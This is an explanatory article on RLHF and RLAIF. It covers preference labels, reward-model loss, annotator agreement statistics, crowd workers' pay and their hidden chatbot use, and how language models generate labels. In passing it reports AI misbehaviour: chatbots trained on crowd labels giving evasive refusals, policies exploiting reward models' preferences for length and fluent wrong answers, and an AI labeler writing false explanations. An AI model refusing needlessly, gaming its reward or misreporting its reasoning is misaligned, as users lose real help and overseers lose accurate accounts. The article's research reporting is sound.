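# Replacing human preference annotators with AI feedback, and what it does to crowd work

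## Preference labels and the people who are paid to make them

A preference label records which of two or more responses to the same prompt, the text a language model is given to answer, a judge finds better. The responses come from a language model like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers collect these labels by the thousand and use them to train the model towards the kind of response that judges prefer. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when people give the labels, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) when a language model, known as the AI labeler, gives them. Annotators, who are paid to give labels, once did nearly all of this work, but language models now do much of it.

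Developers need preference labels because nobody can write down exactly what makes a response good. Unlike a sum, the tone of a letter of condolence can't be checked with a formula. Most people find it easier to say which of two letters is better than to define a good one. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an introduction to the method, Lambert describes preference data as a proxy for a goal that developers cannot state precisely enough to train on directly.

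### A single comparison

The annotator sees a prompt, two responses and some written criteria, and chooses the better response. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. One typical prompt in the paper asks for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for one's career. Suppose one response lists five sensible but bland ideas and the other lists four good ones. The annotator has to decide whether the better advice makes up for the missing fifth idea. The label records only the decision, so the reason for it is lost unless the buyer asks the annotator to give one.

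Buyers often ask annotators for a little more than a choice between two responses. For Meta's Llama 2 model, according to *Creativity Has Left the Chat* (2024), annotators wrote a prompt, chose between two responses, and then marked how much better their choice was, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better/unsure". The two responses came from different variants of the model, to make the pairs more varied. OpenAI's annotators ranked between four and nine responses at a time, which is quicker than judging pairs one by one because a ranking of four responses contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36.

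A change in the written criteria can reverse a label. OpenAI's annotators put helpfulness to the user first when labeling training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Given the same two responses to a risky request, an annotator could therefore correctly prefer one at the first stage and the other at the second.

### From the label to the trained model

RLHF as Ouyang and colleagues practiced it has three stages, and preference labels enter at the second.

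In the first stage, annotators write example answers to prompts, and the developers train a language model to imitate those answers. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts for this. The result is the supervised baseline, the model before any preference training.

In the second stage the supervised baseline produces several responses to each prompt, annotators compare them, and the developers train a separate reward model on the outcome. A reward model takes in a prompt and a response and puts out a single number, the score. OpenAI's training set for it covered about 33,000 prompts. Each comparison reaches the reward model as a triplet: the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected response. Training adjusts the reward model to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average:

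loss = −log σ(score of the preferred response − score of the rejected response)

The symbol σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. The formula is based on a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, in which the difference between two scores is the log odds that a judge will prefer one item to the other. If the reward model scores response A one point above response B, the predicted chance that an annotator prefers A is σ(1) = 1/(1 + 0.368), or about 73%. If the annotator chooses A, the loss is −log 0.73, about 0.31 (with natural logarithms). If the annotator chooses B, the loss is −log 0.27, about 1.31, and training pushes the two scores towards each other. When the scores are equal, the predicted chance is 50% and the loss is about 0.69 for either choice.

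The loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score would leave it unchanged, and a score has no meaning by itself. OpenAI set the zero point by shifting the scale until the example answers written by annotators averaged zero. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste among the things the score compresses into a single number, along with the annotator's psychology and culture and the interface used for the comparison.

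In the third stage, the developers train a copy of the supervised baseline, now called the policy, to earn high scores. The policy answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels at this stage. Annotators' judgments reach the policy only through the reward model, so the policy can be rewarded for following a consistent preference in the labels, such as a preference for long answers.

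Developers commonly add a penalty for drifting too far from the supervised baseline, because some text scores well but reads badly. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) may have seen a mild case of this when they compared the two methods at Google in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. Their trained models often ended summaries with superfluous periods or spaces, which the researchers removed before people judged the summaries.

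Preference training made a large difference to InstructGPT. Annotators preferred its responses to those of the supervised baseline in nearly three-quarters of comparisons. They also preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. The second result reflects the whole training procedure, including the use of example answers, but it helps explain why developers were willing to pay for labels.

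### The step that an AI labeler takes over

The loss uses two scores and a choice, regardless of who made the choice. A developer can therefore replace the annotator with a language model at the comparison step and leave the rest of the training unchanged.

Lee and colleagues compared training on human preferences with training on AI preferences. They started from existing collections of human comparisons, which covered about 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts and more than 40,000 pairs of chatbot responses for each of two dialogue tasks, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. For each task, they trained one reward model on the human choices and another on the choices that PaLM 2, a Google language model, made when given the same prompts and responses and asked which response was better. They then ran reinforcement learning in the same way with both reward models. They also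 tried having the language model directly score responses from the model being trained during reinforcement learning, which removes the need for both the comparison task and the reward model. In both methods, the language model takes over the job of judging responses during training.

Several human tasks lie outside that step:

- **Prompts.** People had written the Reddit posts and the users' side of the conversations. At OpenAI, customers and annotators supplied the prompts.
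- **Model answers.** The supervised baseline for summarization learned from summaries that Reddit users had written, and InstructGPT's from annotators' answers.
- **Instructions.** Someone has to decide what "better" means. Lee and colleagues wrote instructions for their AI labeler, and the detailed version resembled the guidance that human annotators usually get.
- **Final evaluation.** People judged the finished models. Three raters independently assessed each of about 6,000 responses, which makes some 18,000 ratings.

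The last of these was not wholly human even in 2024. The researchers chose which saved version of each policy to send to the raters by having a language model compare the candidates with the supervised baseline and by looking through a dozen examples themselves. Developers can also use models for other tasks. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists synthetic data from other models among the training material. But generating prompts or answers by machine is a separate substitution from using an AI labeler, and evidence that an AI labeler compares responses well does not show that a model can write the prompts or replace people in the final test.

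### How labels reach the buyer

The buyer of preference labels is usually an AI developer, which also sets the criteria. According to *Reimagining Data Work* (2026), small groups of researchers and practitioners write most annotation instructions. The buyer normally reaches annotators through an intermediary, and *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022) distinguishes two main kinds. Crowdsourcing platforms split a job into many small tasks and distribute them to people who work online from home. Business process outsourcing companies take on the whole job under contract. Some annotation firms employ full-time office staff, and *Whose AI Dream?* (2022) points out that their conditions differ considerably from those on the platforms.

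A crowd worker is an annotator who works through an online platform, paid by the task or by the hour, without a permanent job. *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) reports that most data workers there reach international tasks through platforms such as Microworkers, UHRS, Appen and Clickworker, where they count as independent "work providers". The form of payment affects who bears the cost of careful reading. A worker paid by the task who takes twice as long to read both responses earns half as much per hour, while the buyer pays the same for the label. If the worker is paid by the hour, the buyer pays for the extra time.

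OpenAI worked more closely with its InstructGPT labelers than the word "crowd" suggests. It hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data-labeling company. Candidates took a screening test that measured, among other things, how well they spotted potentially harmful responses. Those who passed were given training and detailed instructions, and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. The same people wrote model answers, ranked responses and carried out the main evaluation. An AI labeler could therefore reduce a contractor's hours on one of these tasks without affecting their hours on another.

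Most crowd workers have little to fall back on when tasks run out. *Discipline and Label* (2024) describes platform annotation as piecework with few permanent jobs, few health or retirement benefits and, typically, no way to form a union. A buyer that starts using a language model to label its data can post fewer tasks, which reduces workers' income without a layoff that would appear in any public record.

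Little information about this trade is public. Anthropic's system card confirms that in September 2026 the company was still engaging workers through data work platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", so a leading laboratory was still using human preference labels. The card gives no quantities. A year earlier, the company had told Stanford University researchers that its human-generated data came from internal teams and various outside vendors, and that further details were proprietary. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, from December 2025, therefore gave it no credit for disclosing its sources of human data or what the workers earn.

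Crowdsourcing platforms can lose work to outside vendors as well as to language models. *Making Data Work Count* (2023) notes a shift from crowdsourcing to these vendors, ostensibly for better quality control.

### Preference labeling among other kinds of crowd work

News reports and market figures often group preference labeling with all the other paid work on the same platforms. The tasks have little in common except how workers find them.

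| Work | What the worker receives | What the worker returns |
|---|---|---|
| Preference labeling | A prompt and two or more model responses | A choice or a ranking |
| Image tagging | A picture | The names or outlines of the objects in it |
| Transcription | A recording or a scanned page | The words as text |
| Survey | Questions about the worker's own views or habits | Answers |
| Content moderation | A post, picture or video | A decision on whether it breaks the rules |
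| Writing model answers | A prompt | A complete response |
| Adversarial testing | Access to a model | Prompts that make the model misbehave |

Image tagging was the classic labelling task for crowd workers. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) reports that ImageNet, a collection of pictures that drove much of the progress in computer vision, contains about 14 million annotations from about 25,000 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Whether a picture shows a dog has a right answer, and a buyer can often find it by asking several workers and taking the majority view. Many preference comparisons have no right answer, and in that respect they are closer to survey questions. Ouyang and colleagues say that their method fits the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their annotators and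 researchers, and not to human values at large.

Each kind of crowd work is also exposed to a different form of automation. Speech recognition can take over transcription without affecting preference labeling, and a developer can replace all its preference annotators without changing the demand for image tagging. Survey buyers want to know the respondents' own opinions, so using a model's answers raises a problem of validity that does not arise when a model transcribes a recording. Ibrahim and colleagues quote a market estimate of $2.22 billion for data collection and labeling worldwide in 2022, but that total does not show how much was spent on comparing chatbot responses. The closure of Mechanical Turk, which carried many kinds of tasks, also does not by itself show how much preference labeling people have lost.

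Anyone switching to an AI labeler, or judging someone else's switch, needs to know whether AI labels can replace human ones in training, how reliable the labels from each source are, and how the switch affects the work and income of the people who used to do the labeling.

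## Measuring how reliable the human labels are

Developers usually judge an AI labeler by how often it agrees with human annotators, but that figure means little unless they also know how often the annotators agree with each other. If two careful annotators agree on 73% of comparisons, an AI labeler that agrees with them 73% of the time does as well as a third annotator would. The same 73% would be a poor result on a task where annotators agree 95% of the time.

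Most preference comparisons have no right answer, so researchers have several annotators label the same ones independently and count how often the labels match. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror et al., 2026) treats agreement clearly above chance, even if modest, as evidence that the annotators share a signal.

### Raw agreement and agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement is the share of comparisons on which two annotators give the same label. On a two-way choice it overstates reliability, because two people tossing coins would agree half the time. Suppose two annotators judge the same 200 pairs of responses, with these results:

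| | Annotator 2 prefers A | Annotator 2 prefers B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 prefers A | 75 | 25 | 100 |
| Annotator 1 prefers B | 25 | 75 | 100 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

They agree on 150 pairs, or 75%. Each annotator chose A half the time, so by chance alone they would have disagreed on 100 pairs. They actually disagreed on 50. Krippendorff's alpha compares the two rates of disagreement:

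alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance) = 1 − 0.25/0.50 = 0.50

An alpha of 0 means agreement at chance level and 1 means full agreement, so these annotators are halfway between the two. (The exact formula corrects slightly for sample size and gives 0.501.) Cohen's kappa, for two annotators, and Fleiss' kappa, for more, work in nearly the same way. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) reports real figures close to those in the table. Three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, with a raw agreement of 71.4% and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.428.

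The correction for chance agreement grows when one label is much more common than the other. If both annotators choose A for 70% of the pairs, chance alone produces 58% agreement, and raw agreement of 75% gives an alpha of only about 0.40. In an extreme case from *PairPref* (2026), two annotators agreed on one question 97.75% of the time, but one answer was so common that chance would have produced 97.77% agreement, and kappa was −0.010. Buyers of preference labels can avoid most of this problem by randomizing which response appears first, which keeps the two labels about equally common.

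Whether researchers allow ties, and how they count them, also affects how reliable annotators look. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five annotators who could call a tie reached an alpha of 0.47 on 120 pairs of answers, which suggests moderate reliability. Most of their disagreements were between a tie and a firm choice. In cases where both annotators being compared chose a side, the average kappa was 0.68, which makes the same people look quite reliable.

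### Agreement in the main preference datasets

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes how OpenAI trained people to compare summaries of Reddit posts. New labelers practiced on a shared set of comparisons, and for some of these they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. They stayed on only if they worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. On one subset of the data, labelers matched researchers' choices 77% of the time (±2 points), and researchers matched each other 73% of the time (±4 points). The gap is within the margin of error, and the screening had favored labelers who agreed with the researchers. Over the whole training set, labelers matched each other 72% of the time.

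Labelers for OpenAI's InstructGPT project agreed at similar rates on a much wider range of prompts. Ouyang and colleagues found that the screened labelers who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, hired through the same suppliers but without the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time, so the screening does not seem to explain the agreement.

Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) took a looser approach, letting crowd workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. The researchers selected workers for their writing and did not filter them by label quality. When the researchers labeled about 320 comparisons themselves, they agreed with the crowd workers only about 63% of the time. They suspected the sample was poor, because their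 reward model also did worse on it than on the full test set. At the high end, annotators in *TaP* (2025) agreed on nearly 80% of 300 pairs.

The last column of this table converts each figure to an approximate alpha, assuming the two labels are equally common and there are no ties.

| Study | Who was compared | Raw agreement | Approximate alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Labelers with researchers | 77% | 0.54 |
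| Stiennon and colleagues | Researchers with each other | 73% | 0.46 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Screened labelers with each other | 72.6% | 0.45 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Unscreened labelers with each other | 77.3% | 0.55 |
| Bai and colleagues | Crowd workers with researchers | 63% | 0.26 |
| *TaP* | Annotators with each other | Nearly 80% | 0.60 |

In newer datasets, annotators often rate how much better one response is, and researchers then measure agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. With the usual quadratic weights, a four-step disagreement on the scale counts sixteen times as much as a one-step disagreement. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) calculated a weighted kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref, a set of about 10,000 comparisons, and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, a dataset from the chip company NVIDIA. *HelpSteer3-Preference*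 (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.890 for NVIDIA's next dataset, which has over 40,000 comparisons by more than 6,400 annotators.

The jump to 0.890 partly reflects how the researchers filtered the labels, so it doesn't show that the annotators had become that much more reliable. Three to five people judged each pair, and the researchers kept the three judgments that were closest to each other. They also dropped pairs on which even those three were far apart. This filtering raises agreement however the annotators judge. If five people chose between two responses by tossing coins, at least three would always make the same choice, so keeping the three closest labels would produce perfect agreement even though the labels were random.

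*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports the weighted kappa for helpfulness ratings at each stage of this process. It started at 0.465, rose to 0.706 after the team clarified its guidelines, removed annotators who often disagreed with the others and kept the three closest ratings, and reached 0.791 after the team dropped the samples whose ratings varied most. The finished dataset leaves out about half of all the annotations. A developer who compares an AI labeler only with the remaining labels therefore gives it an easier test than the annotators had.

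The evidence is mixed on whether discarding labels also improves training. Stiennon and colleagues found that filtering generally made their reward model less accurate, and that leaving out the workers with the poorest agreement did not help. HelpSteer2's results suggest that filtering might help. A reward model trained on its roughly 10,000 pairs scored 88.8% on a standard test, while the same base model trained on Anthropic's much larger crowd-worker dataset scored 73.9%. But the two datasets also differ in their prompts, responses and form of ratings, so filtering may not be the reason for the higher score.

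### Crowd workers compared with experts

MultiPref allows a direct comparison of crowd workers and experts. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), two ordinary crowd workers and two experts with a graduate degree in the relevant field judged every pair. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) looked at the 2,885 pairs on which the two crowd workers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The two groups still gave different labels on 23.6% of these pairs, counting a tie as a label, and chose opposite winners on 9.2%. The experts were not a firm standard either, since the two who judged a pair disagreed 50.1% of the time over the whole dataset.

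The choice of annotators had less effect on the overall ranking of models. Six models ranked in the same order whichever group's labels Jha used, although Jha estimates an 86% chance that at least one would change place if there were ten models. A reward model learns from individual comparisons, where the differences between groups do not average out. Jha expects these differences to carry over into training but did not test this.

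Crowd workers can agree with each other and still miss what experts see. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) describes this in SummEval, a 2021 collection of rated summaries. The crowd workers' alpha was 0.49, while the experts' was 0.41 in their first round and 0.71 in their second. A buyer who looked only at agreement would have preferred the crowd to the first-round experts, yet the two groups' average scores were almost uncorrelated. The crowd workers tended to give a summary similar scores on every criterion, a pattern known as a halo effect, which *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) also found. On factual consistency, the crowd's median rating had an alpha of −0.35 against the experts, which is worse than chance.

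Experts' advantage over lay raters is clearest when the criteria come from a profession. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), both groups rated replies that offered emotional support. The reliability of expert ratings was 0.80 for how far a reply soothed the user and 0.69 for how far it helped the user see the problem differently, compared with 0.27 and 0.26 for lay ratings. The exact gap is uncertain because the study used different statistics for the two groups and the experts rated only a small sample, but the gap is too wide for these limitations to explain all of it. Even among experts, reliability was only 0.40 for whether a reply endorsed what the user had said.

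### Why annotators disagree

Careless annotators add random error. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, describe it with a simple formula, which they designed for chatbot users who choose between two answers:

chance of choosing A = 1/2 + η × (p − 1/2)

Here p is the share of all people who would prefer A, and η is the person's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. If 80% of people would prefer A, a fully attentive person (η = 1) chooses A with a probability of 80%, and someone who clicks at random (η = 0) does so with a probability of 50%. At η = 0.5, the probability is 65%. Careless work can also raise the cost of usable labels. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of how people read the word "they", the researchers had to discard the work of 23 of their 41 crowd workers. The researchers had paid all 41, so 100 usable answers cost $93.33 instead of the nominal $40.98.

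Using more annotators can reduce this kind of error. If three annotators each pick the better response 83% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, any two of them agree on about 72% of comparisons and the majority of the three is right about 92% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, but they usually paid for only one label per comparison so they could cover more comparisons. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that simple majority voting treats all annotators as equally reliable and their mistakes as unrelated. Better methods estimate each annotator's error rate from the pattern of agreement and give reliable annotators more weight.

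The same arithmetic applies when nobody makes a mistake. If 83% of people sincerely prefer one response and 17% the other, two people chosen at random will again agree about 72% of the time, and the majority of three will pick the more popular response about 92% of the time. A gain from voting therefore does not show that the outvoted labels were wrong.

Annotators seem to disagree mostly because their tastes differ. Zhang and colleagues sorted samples of disagreements from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 by cause, allowing several causes for each. Response length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. In one, the user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the annotators had to choose between an answer of 356 words and one of 53. Factual errors and broken outputs played a part in only 14% and 24%. Sorting the cases required judgment,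 and the researchers agreed with one another moderately, with a kappa of just under 0.6. Experts differ over taste too. When they compared research reports, their kappa was 0.503 for law and regulation but 0.348 for the arts.

When annotators disagree because their tastes differ, adding more annotators measures the split more precisely but does not remove it. Most training methods then discard the information about that split. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models scored one response above the other by about as much when annotators were divided as when they agreed.

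When instructions are vague, annotators judge responses by different criteria. For example, they may disagree about whether a response should lose marks for ignoring an earlier part of the conversation, and hiring more annotators only adds more interpretations. Vague prompts have the same effect, and they contributed to about a fifth of the disagreements in both datasets. Agreement between OpenAI's researchers ranged from about 65% to 80%, depending on the difficulty of the comparisons, but reached about 95% on comparisons they had discussed. People can therefore settle most disagreements by talking, though labels given after a discussion are no longer independent.

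The effect of time pressure is harder to isolate. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowd workers rated 900 chatbot responses, and the alpha between each worker and the average of the others was only 0.320. The paper suggests that workers may have lacked subject knowledge or time for each task, but this was an impression from reading the disagreements, not an experimental result. If haste makes all annotators skip the same check, a second or third annotator will miss the same error as the first.

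Annotators sometimes disagree with their own earlier judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs again after three days without seeing their earlier answers, and they chose the same side in 68% of 75 comparisons. The sample is small, but *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found a similar problem in PRISM, a larger dataset. The typical annotator's scores there differed by at least 15 points on more than half of the pairs of similar prompts. To deal with this instability, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested its models only on comparisons where people had called one response "much better".

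### Errors that annotators share

Majority voting can make a shared error more common. If each annotator has a 60% chance of preferring a fluent but wrong answer, a majority of three annotators will prefer it about 65% of the time. High agreement does not rule this out, because people who make the same mistake agree with each other.

Length is the best-documented influence on annotators' preferences. People preferred summaries from OpenAI's larger trained model to those written by Reddit users, but the model's summaries were also longer. After correcting for length, Stiennon and colleagues found that people still preferred the model's summaries about 65% of the time, roughly 5 points less than before the correction. Some of the effect may be legitimate, since a longer summary can cover more of the post. The preference for length also seems to vary between projects. The correlation between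 length and rated helpfulness was 0.20 in NVIDIA's first HelpSteer dataset and 0.08 in the second, but both the annotators and the responses had changed.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a preference for fluent wrong answers among the common errors in preference data. Anthropic did not expect its crowd workers to do much fact-checking, and they often preferred responses containing web links that did not work, which they could have discovered by clicking. Anthropic's reward model, trained on these workers' labels, also strongly preferred a polished account of US presidential elections to an honest "I don't know". The account gave the total number of electors as 270, the number needed to win, instead of 538. The labels may not fully explain this preference, because researchers had written both responses by hand and the model had learned only from machine-written ones.

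Flattery is harder to detect, because people may not know that it has influenced them. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) used a language model to sort the reasons annotators gave for their choices. Only 1.4% of the explanations mentioned factors related to flattery, such as a response that echoed the prompt, and 5.9% mentioned style. The paper attributes these low rates to its instruction to focus on substance. But earlier studies it cites found that both kinds of factor substantially influence people's judgments, and few annotators would write that they chose an answer because it agreed with them.

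People do better at ignoring the order of the responses, a known weakness of AI labelers. In HelpSteer3-Preference, the average judgment was −0.003 on a scale from −3 (favoring the first response) to +3 (favoring the second).

### Whether people made the labels

All of these figures assume that the annotators did the work themselves. In 2023 Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West tested this assumption in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. They had 44 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk summarize abstracts of medical papers, recorded their keystrokes to see who pasted text, and ran the summaries through a program trained to recognize ChatGPT's writing. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. The sample was small and covered one platform a few months after ChatGPT's release. Summarizing is also especially easy to hand to a chatbot.

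Later evidence suggests that the practice has lasted. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, cite a 2025 study in which 34% of participants on the platform Prolific admitted using language models for open-ended questions. They also surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed the use of language models, which is weak evidence of how many workers used them. Nine respondents admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey.

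These measurements concern written text, so they do not give a rate of chatbot use for preference labels, which are clicks with no prose to inspect. A worker paid by the task could save time by asking a chatbot to compare two long responses. NVIDIA barred the annotators of HelpSteer3-Preference from using language models and asked them to explain each choice in a sentence or two. The explanations give the buyer some text to check, but a chatbot can write those too.

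Even moderate copying would distort a comparison between people and models. Suppose that any two people agree on 75% of comparisons, that an AI labeler agrees with people equally often, and that a third of the annotators secretly submit that AI labeler's choices. Agreement between annotators rises only to about 78%, because both annotators are copying in only one pair in nine. Agreement between the AI labeler and the annotators rises to about 83%, so the AI labeler would appear more reliable than a person even though it is no better.

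Buyers can hide comparisons with a known answer among the rest (golden questions) or repeat an earlier comparison (self-consistency checks), both of which Cai and Li mention. These checks can catch people who click at random, but someone who copies from a capable chatbot will probably pass. In the survey, 44 researchers had noticed workers using language models. The most common signs were an AI-like writing style and unusually fast work, each named by 28 of the 44, and only five used automated detectors. Researchers also warned workers, disabled copying and pasting, or added puzzles meant to stop bots. Prolific tells workers not to use AI tools, but *Crowdsourcing or AI-Sourcing?* in Communications of the ACM calls detection an "arms race" and expects such bans to be very hard to enforce.

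All of these checks can flag honest people. Fluent writers and experienced workers also produce smooth text quickly. Consistency checks can fail honest annotators too. If they repeat their choice 68% of the time, as in the three-day test, a rule that demands the same answer on at least seven of ten repeats would fail about 40% of them. The survey did not measure how many accusations were false, but of the 44 researchers, 17 responded to their suspicions by rejecting submissions, 17 by blocking workers and seven by withholding payment. Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet reliably tell human answers from AI-assisted ones in crowdsourced text, so some of those workers may have lost pay for work they had done themselves.

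## Producing preference labels with a language model

A developer who suspects annotators of copying from a chatbot can query a language model directly, controlling the instructions and recording every output. The first experiment with RLAIF, described in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), did this only for judgments of harmlessness. Anthropic trained a chatbot using a single reward model, which learned from 135,296 human comparisons of which response was more helpful and 182,831 machine comparisons of which was less harmful. A language model therefore produced 57% of the reward model's labels.

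### Written principles instead of harmlessness labels

The "constitution" in the paper's title was a list of 16 short principles about harm. For each comparison, the researchers drew one at random and asked the AI labeler to apply it. Under one principle, the labeler had to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. Drawing from all 16 seemed to produce a more robust reward model than using a single principle. The researchers chose the principles ad hoc and wrote that a larger group of stakeholders should redevelop them.

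The pairs of responses for the AI labeler came from a model trained to imitate answers that an earlier model had revised. When a user asked how to hack into a neighbor's wifi, for example, the earlier model recommended an app. The researchers had it criticize and rewrite its answer, and the new version told the user that hacking would invade the neighbor's privacy.

Written principles are quicker to change than a set of human labels. In Anthropic's earlier project, crowd workers chose the more harmless response, and they often rewarded evasive answers such as "I can't answer that". The company later decided that a chatbot should explain its refusals, but the labels it had bought still favored evasion. With an AI labeler, a developer can edit a principle and have the model label everything again. Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory or overreacting responses,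 and the trained chatbot seemed to improve.

People still did much of the work. Crowd workers wrote 42,496 of the 182,831 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, and a language model wrote the rest. Crowd workers also gave all the helpfulness labels. The model that wrote the critiques and revisions had been trained with human helpfulness labels. The researchers wrote the principles and some worked examples for the labeler. To test the finished models, crowd workers made about 18,400 comparisons.

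### From two responses to a soft label

Lee and colleagues used a similar procedure in their experiments at Google, and their published prompts show each step. Each prompt starts with instructions. In the short version for summaries, they told PaLM 2 that it was an expert rater and asked it to output 1 or 2 to indicate the better summary. The detailed version also defined coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality in a few sentences each. A developer can then add worked examples with answers. The post and the two summaries come next, and the prompt ends with "Preferred Summary=" so that the natural continuation is a digit. For harmlessness, the researchers asked for the more harmful response, so the digit marked the response to reject.

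A developer can have the labeler reason before it chooses, which is called chain-of-thought prompting. Each label then takes two calls to the model. For the first call, the researchers replaced the prompt's ending with a request to explain which summary was better. For the second, they pasted the explanation into the original prompt and restored the ending "Preferred Summary=".

The label comes from the model's probabilities, so the model does not need to write out a choice. A language model produces text in small units called tokens, and at each point it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The researchers took the probabilities of "1" and "2", the tokens for the two responses, and rescaled them to add up to 1. Because AI labelers tend to favor one position, they repeated the procedure with the responses swapped and averaged the results.

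Suppose a labeler compares responses A and B and produces these (invented) probabilities:

| Run | Shown first | Probability of "1" | Probability of "2" | Rescaled probability for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.60 ÷ 0.75 = 0.80 |
| 2 | B | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.36 ÷ 0.80 = 0.45 |
| Average | | | | 0.625 |

Each run favors the response that came first, so the two runs produce different winners. The first run favors A more strongly than the second favors B, so the developer stores an average of 0.625 for A and 0.375 for B. This is a soft label, while a hard label would record only that A won. If the labeler had ignored the content and given the first response 0.80 both times, the average would have been 0.50, which favors neither response. Swapping therefore turns pure position bias into an uninformative label instead of a wrong one, but it requires twice as many calls.

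A reward model can learn from soft labels with a small change to the loss. If d is the score of A minus the score of B, the loss for this pair is:

loss = −0.625 × log σ(d) − 0.375 × log σ(−d)

The loss is smallest when σ(d) = 0.625, which means d = log(0.625 ÷ 0.375), or about 0.51. Training therefore moves A's score towards a lead of about half a point. With a hard label, the second term disappears and the loss keeps shrinking as the gap grows, so training pushes the scores apart even when the choice was close.

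Bai and colleagues found that soft labels worked much better than hard ones when the labeler answered without reasoning. They suspected this was because the probabilities were fairly well calibrated, so that about 70% of the choices made with 70% confidence, for example, were right. When the labeler reasons first, the probabilities are no longer well calibrated, because the explanation usually ends by naming a winner, which makes the next token almost certain. The researchers therefore limited these probabilities to between 40% and 60%. With a 60% label, the reward model is trained toward a gap of only 0.41 points between the two responses' scores. A looser limit of 20% to 80% helped less, and with no limit the trained chatbot gave more extreme responses.

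A soft label of 0.625 reflects the labeling model's uncertainty, not the share of people who would prefer A. The model can produce a label near 0 or 1 for a pair on which people are evenly split.

### Prompts, model size and position bias

Lee and colleagues tested different prompts by counting how often the labeler's choice matched the human one, on 3,000 to 4,000 pairs per task. They used PaLM 2, a model from 2023, so the figures are history and do not measure what current models can do. This table shows some of the results for the largest version:

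| Prompt | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short instructions | 76.1% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Short, with reasoning | 77.5% | 69.1% | 70.6% |
| Short, with two examples | 75.7% | 66.8% | 72.1% |
| Detailed instructions | 77.4% | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| Detailed, with reasoning | 78.0% | 67.8% | 70.1% |
| Detailed, with reasoning and two examples | 76.8% | 67.4% | 69.2% |

The prompt made only a small difference. The best prompt for each task beat the short instructions by 1.9, 1.3 and 2.7 points, and with this many pairs the sampling error on each figure is about ±1.5 points. Reasoning raised agreement on summaries with both sets of instructions, but on the other two tasks it made a noticeable difference only with the short ones. Examples helped on harmlessness and slightly lowered agreement elsewhere. With eight examples and detailed instructions, agreement on summaries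 fell to 69.8%. A poor choice of examples does not seem to explain this drop, because when the researchers tried ten randomly chosen examples one at a time, the best only matched the 76.1% reached with none.

The explanations were sometimes false. One post came from someone whose girlfriend had not yet started college. PaLM 2 rejected the first of two summaries partly on the grounds that it described her as a graduate, when it actually referred to her "lack of college graduation". The choice was still reasonable because the rejected summary was clumsy. A developer who checks labels by reading the explanations could therefore reject a good label because its explanation is false, or accept a bad one because its explanation is plausible.

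The top figure of 78.0% is slightly above the 73% to 77% human agreement that Stiennon and colleagues reported on the same kind of data, but the comparison favors the AI labeler. For summaries, Lee and colleagues kept only the pairs on which the human annotator had been highly confident, and these are probably easier than average.

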